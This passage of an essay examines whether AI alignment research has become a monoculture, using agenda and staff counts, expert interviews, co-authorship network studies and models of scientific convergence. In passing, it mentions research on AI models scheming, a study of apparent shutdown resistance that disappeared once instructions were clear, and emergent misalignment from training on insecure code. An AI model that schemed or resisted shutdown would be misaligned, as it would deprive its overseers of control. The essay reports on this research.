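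PIBBSS's experience supports part of this. Fellows with little research experience struggled more and needed more structure, so the organisers became less willing to admit people without graduate-level experience. Refine's five participants did best at understanding the alignment problem, which an apprenticeship also teaches. Several alignment researchers said the five understood it deeply by the end, though some of them had worked on alignment before and other researchers gave negative feedback.

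Shimi would reply that people learn an established agenda's blind spots along with its skills. A low success rate is also a poor reason to stop trying if one success can give a whole organisation years of work, as it has at Simplex. The people best placed to call a new agenda weak usually have a research agenda of their own, so their verdict is hard to take at face value.

The case for joining an existing agenda is strong for someone who has never done research, but much weaker for a physicist or neuroscientist who has. When Shai came to alignment, he could already design an experiment and recognise a surprising result, but he needed time, some money and collaborators who knew which networks to test.

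## Whether alignment research has become a monoculture

AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and Refine all started from the belief that alignment research lacked variety. Some critics go further and call the field a monoculture, comparing it to farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. They mean that the field has so few distinct problems, methods or assumptions that one shared error could mislead most of it. People sometimes also use the word for the researchers themselves, when a small circle writes most of the papers and its members mainly work with one another. Each claim needs its own evidence, because researchers' ideas can be similar or varied regardless of how closely they work together.

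### Many problems, unevenly shared out

The most detailed list of live agendas is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its compilers went through a year of preprints, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter, and spent about two hours on each entry. The edition on LessWrong, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has 74 agendas with public output that year. Adding up the papers and posts under each gives this picture:

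| Broad approach | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring models from the outside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and attacks on current models | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Alignment of many agents or whole societies | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
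| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

One measure of variety is the chance that two outputs picked at random belong to the same agenda. With 74 agendas, that chance is about 2.4 per cent, the same as if the field had 42 agendas of equal size. With the seven broad approaches, it is about 22 per cent, as if there were only four or five of equal size. How varied the field looks therefore depends on how finely one divides it, and also on what one counts as part of it, a question on which Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus.

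The counts are rough because some papers appear under several agendas, and one reader complained that an entry contained invented titles. The compilers also say they mostly capture work that is already easy to write a paper about, so the list probably misses some of the strangest ideas.

People are spread less evenly across research areas than papers are. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, work on adjusting models' behaviour through training, while 100 to 200 work on reverse-engineering networks and 1 to 10 on how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's character. Many of the estimated ranges are very wide, such as 5 to 50 people for AI control.

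A different count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, sorts about 645 staff into research areas by employer. Interpretability has about 120, evaluations 100 and agent foundations 18, of whom ten were at MIRI before it changed course. But each organisation gets only one label, so all 40 Anthropic staff in the count are listed as interpretability researchers, although the company also works on control and oversight. A third of the total falls under "miscellaneous", and one organisation appears twice.

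The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, also matches agendas to the core problems they address. Twenty-four agendas deal with the difficulty of specifying human values, and six with corrigibility. This shows an imbalance, but the list of core problems comes from one researcher's 2023 blog post, and the website presents the list as one particular view of the field.

On this evidence, alignment research is not a monoculture in the problems it studies. Even a small agenda such as debate had six publications in a year, and an error in one agenda would not invalidate most of the others.

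### Experiments on today's models

The charge of monoculture is stronger for methods. The three largest approaches account for nearly four-fifths of the listed work, and most of that is experiments on existing language models. Researchers who attack models, retrain them or read their activations all rely on the dangerous systems of the future resembling the ones they can test now. Proponents of one small agenda in the survey question this assumption, arguing that the present tools for reading and steering models will not transfer if later AI runs on a different kind of computing.

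Researchers know that focusing on language models is a bet on what human-level AI will look like. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some additions, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that many people once thought the first general AI would look like AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human players at Go, because it was the most exciting breakthrough at the time. Two of the seven wanted to concentrate on language models regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist.

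Researchers can also converge on a method because the evidence supports it. Evan Hubinger told McLean that theoretical work was the best option before capable general-purpose models were available, and that the best work had since become empirical. If he is right, people in different cities would have made the same switch without consulting each other, though they would still all be relying on the same method if it failed.

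A common method is less risky when other groups check the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of its own result. It would be fairer to count how many papers had been independently checked two years after publication.

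### What researchers take for granted

Shared assumptions are the hardest part of the monoculture charge to test because people rarely write down what they take for granted. McLean's interviews help because the experts gave their own views of the whole problem. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the gradual loss of human influence or the collapse of institutions. McLean had expected less opposition to the standard views.

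Four of the 17 experts thought that people in AI safety deferred too much to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Nine objected to the field's reliance on long theoretical arguments, which suggests that deference has limits. The sample was small, and McLean chose it partly for diversity of opinion, so it probably overstates how much the field disagrees. Nobody from MIRI took part. All 17 thought that AI might pose an existential risk, so the interviews cannot show how the field would look to someone who doubts that.

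Drexler, whose work on AI services departed from the usual picture of a single agent, thinks the field has made a more basic error. He accuses it of an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma", the unexamined belief that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. In his view, AI systems need not have a single viewpoint or a drive to survive, because they did not evolve as animals did, in single bodies that had to survive to reproduce. A few agendas avoid the assumption. "Scientist AI", for example, aims at a system that models the world without pursuing goals in it, but it had only two listed outputs in 2025.

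Gillian Hadfield gave McLean another example. She said that many technically trained researchers assume there is a fixed set of human values for an AI to learn, whereas social scientists see norms as something people continually produce by dealing with one another. The survey lists several agendas that take the social scientists' view, which together have about as many outputs as AI control, so the assumption has organised opponents within the field.

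The best-documented worry concerns research on scheming by AI models. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare it to the ape language research of the 1970s, when scientists who taught chimpanzees to sign read too much into what the animals did. They observe that most papers on scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expect very capable AI soon. Such authors may be quick to interpret odd behaviour as scheming. The critics think the risk is real and want stricter experiments on it. In one such experiment, DeepMind's study of the shutdown script, the apparent resistance disappeared once the instructions were clear.

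### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest study of collaboration. It measures how far people who study catastrophic or technical risks are separated from those who study present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors from 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper with only safety keywords as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors in the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

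Their headline result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. The separate figures are 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. Although both are lower than the total, the three figures match exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration that involves a mixed author. For every 100 collaborations between the two fields, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, would stay within one field. Yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network are mixed, so the headline figure seems to describe only collaborations among the other 49 per cent.

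The divide between safety and ethics looks real but moderate when compared with chance. About 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics author pairs are connected within five co-authorship steps, against 21.5 per cent when the labels are random. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. That figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so it mostly reflects a few people writing a great many papers.

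The study cannot show how varied safety research is, because it counts a collaboration between an interpretability researcher and a decision theorist as within safety, just like one between two people who have shared a method for years. The sample also leaves out blog posts and preprints.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics overlaps more in topics than in authors. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate the risks of more capable systems, while ethics researchers dealt with injustice and harms that had already occurred. Both groups worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance, which suggests that separate circles can arrive at some of the same problems.

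Transformer makes the broadest case that the social circle is too small. It traces careers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations linked to effective altruism. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows, because he would have to vet a stranger. Eight of McLean's 17 experts also called the field too insular, partly because of its distance from academia, AI ethics and the social sciences.

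This is good evidence of a close network, but Transformer infers the effect on research rather than measuring it. Its claim that work gathers around "a few small clusters" fits the broad approaches in the table better than the 74 agendas. DeepMind's shift away from autoencoders also shows that a group at the centre of the network can abandon a fashionable method when the results disappoint.

### Convergence without a shared building

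People can form a close network without sharing an office. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They find that its members develop and pass on ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

All four channels can influence people at a distance. A student in Warsaw can read the most popular posts on LessWrong and follow a careers adviser's list of promising topics. Forecasts affect the choice of topic less directly, by changing how much time people think they have. Someone who expects human-level AI within three years has little reason to start on a theory that would take ten to develop. Prizes pay people to answer a question that somebody else has chosen, as in the competition on eliciting latent knowledge run by Christiano's research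 centre. Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture and do not estimate how much each channel contributes, but their account still makes it risky to attribute tenants' views to a hub when they could have picked them up online.

A striking paper can have the same effect. Early in 2025, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. By the end of the year, the survey listed 17 outputs on this "emergent misalignment" from OpenAI, academics and independent groups. Anyone who could retrain a small open model could contribute, and hundreds of people had reason to do so.

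Funding is another possible cause. Arb Research's survey, which Coefficient Giving paid for, names funders for 26 agendas on the behaviour and internals of current models. AI companies appear 20 times and Coefficient Giving 11 times. Critics who blame a single philanthropist therefore overlook the companies, although these counts don't show how much each funder gave.

The collapse of FTX comes close to a natural experiment on how funding affects researchers' choice of topics, though not on how location does. Some researchers suddenly lost grants for reasons unrelated to their topics. If they then moved towards the remaining funders' interests while similar researchers with other grants did not, the loss of funding probably caused the shift. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

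Access to models may also influence what researchers study. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to study the most advanced systems, and that work without such access can feel less relevant. However, some company employees report having little more access than academics do. If access matters more than proximity, two people at neighbouring desks should work on different things when only one of them can use an unreleased model. If proximity matters more, their topics should still converge, as those of neighbouring labs did in Catalini's study.

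### Why concentration can mislead

Suppose that a new method for catching deceptive models truly works 60 per cent of the time, and that researchers give it up if it succeeds in four or fewer of ten trials. The chance of such an unlucky run is

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.17, summing over k from 0 to 4.

If the whole field follows one pilot study, it abandons a good method about 17 per cent of the time. If three groups each run ten trials and judge only by their own results, all three abandon the method about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.166³).

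But three groups have also run 30 trials instead of ten. If they pool their results and give up after 12 or fewer successes, the risk is about 2 per cent. Most of the improvement thus comes from having more evidence, and a smaller part from judging separately. Separate judgement also has a cost, which appears when the method is poor and works only 30 per cent of the time:

| Arrangement | Everyone drops a good method (works 60% of the time) | Someone keeps a poor method (works 30% of the time) |
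|---|---|---|
| All follow one pilot of 10 trials | 17% | 15% |
| Three groups judge by their own 10 trials | 0.5% | 39% |
| Three groups pool 30 trials | 2% | 8% |

These figures assume that the groups' results are independent. If all three groups use the same faulty test, they are no better than one. For example, another team judging autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activations would not have exposed the weakness of that measure.

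The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied a fuller version of this problem, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. Each scientist in a network chooses between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Those who favour the new method try it several times, and everyone sees their neighbours' results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Those who favour the old method produce no evidence about the new one. In a fully connected group, one bad run can therefore persuade everyone to abandon the new method, and then there are no further results to correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist sees results from only two others, someone who hasn't seen the bad run is often still testing the new method. Zollman found that sparse networks reached the right answer more often but took longer.

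In 2010 he added that scientists with stubborn opinions could protect a well-connected group in the same way. But variety helps in this model only if it is temporary. Combining stubbornness with poor communication did harm, because the group then failed to settle on the better method even when the evidence was good.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) ran the model over a much wider range of settings and found that sparse networks helped only when the problem was hard, meaning there were few scientists, few trials at a time and little difference between the methods. In other settings, more connected groups were about as reliable and much faster. Alignment research may well meet the conditions for a hard problem, since it has few people and its experiments often give unclear answers. Nobody can measure the settings well enough to be sure, so the model is more useful for explaining how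 concentration could go wrong than for estimating how much is too much.

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) provides evidence from real science. It compares 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene with a large set of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction. The main analysis covered 2,493 claims that several papers supported and whose effects were consistent across experimental conditions.

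A community counted as centralised if a few authors had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication were almost two-thirds lower in the most centralised communities than in the least centralised. Among widely supported claims, those from decentralised communities had a 45 per cent higher predicted chance of replicating. Wide support from a centralised community was about as good evidence for a claim as a single paper. Papers that shared authors agreed with each other 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for papers by separate teams.

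*Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, suggests that these correlations may arise because outside labs choose to follow up the results most likely to hold. Evans replied that labs can hardly know which results will hold before they start, and thought it more likely that groups repeat their own earlier findings even when these are wrong. Danchev pointed out that if outsiders had only avoided unreliable results, the insiders' papers should have contradicted one another, and they almost never did. His answer is reasonable, though he accepted that the findings do not establish a cause.

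Drug researchers could check their claims against automated experiments run independently of the published literature. Alignment researchers have no comparable independent test for their most important claims, such as whether a method will still work on a much more capable system. They have to rely more on disagreement among themselves, so overlapping authorship is a greater concern than it is in pharmacology.

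### The case for concentration

Spreading researchers across many agendas also has drawbacks. If the roughly 645 people in the staff count were divided equally among 74 agendas, each agenda would have about nine. That may be enough to write papers on debate, but it is hardly enough to propose a method, attack it, repair it and have someone uninvolved repeat the experiments. A small field can gain a lot when its members agree to work on the same few things, as the phage treaty showed.

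Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones, because partners who know each other spend less effort explaining and coordinating. Altair saves the same effort by preferring people he knows. Newcomers also pick up unwritten skills fastest where several experienced people work on similar things.

Speed matters more to alignment researchers than to most scientists. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to stand around writing papers. For such a person, a network that decides quickly may be better than one that is right more often but takes ten years longer. This argument depends on the forecast, however, and forecasts are among the beliefs that the community shares. If the forecast is wrong, everyone will have misjudged at the same time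 how much time they had for checking.

Concentration seems easier to defend in carrying out a research programme than in judging whether it works. A dozen people can reasonably share an office, a codebase and a hypothesis, but it is less sensible for the same people to review each other's papers, advise the funders and select the next mentors.

### Remedies and the mechanisms they address

Roytburg and Miller recommend bringing the safety and ethics communities together through common benchmarks, joint conference tracks that require co-authors from both technical and social sciences, and mixed review panels. This would help expose the assumptions shared within each community, because outsiders are more likely to notice them. But the separation between the communities is also a source of variety, and a common benchmark would give both the same blind spots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would avoid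 some of this risk by having the two sides work on shared problems while keeping their disagreements explicit, for instance in workshops where each tries to refute the other or in joint attacks on a system.

Navaie proposes a code of eight research norms, including independent verification, with a scoring guide for journals, funders and laboratories. The code addresses unreliable results rather than a narrow choice of topics, so it would be useful even if everyone worked on one problem. A group that adopts strict rules alone publishes more slowly than its rivals, so Navaie looks to institutions to make the change together. The code would also need people willing to repeat other people's experiments, which earns less credit than proposing a new idea.

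Danchev and colleagues favour policies that encourage decentralised collaborations between people who have not worked together before. An alignment funder could set aside part of each large grant for a team with no authors in common with the original one to test its findings. Having more funders would help diversify the topics studied, provided that they do not all consult the same advisers. Companies could widen model access by letting outside researchers examine their strongest systems. That would allow more people to check the companies' claims, but it might also draw even more researchers into experiments on current models.

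Changing where researchers work is probably the weakest remedy for a monoculture on its own. Closing a hub leaves the forums, funders and friendships intact, and when Lightcone shut its Berkeley offices, many of the same people were soon sharing space again. Changing who sits together looks more promising, because among labs that became neighbours in Paris, those with little in common gained most. A hub's operator could offer a desk for a year to a social scientist who studies norms, or to a statistician who doubts the published results, with funding that does not depend on their neighbours' approval.
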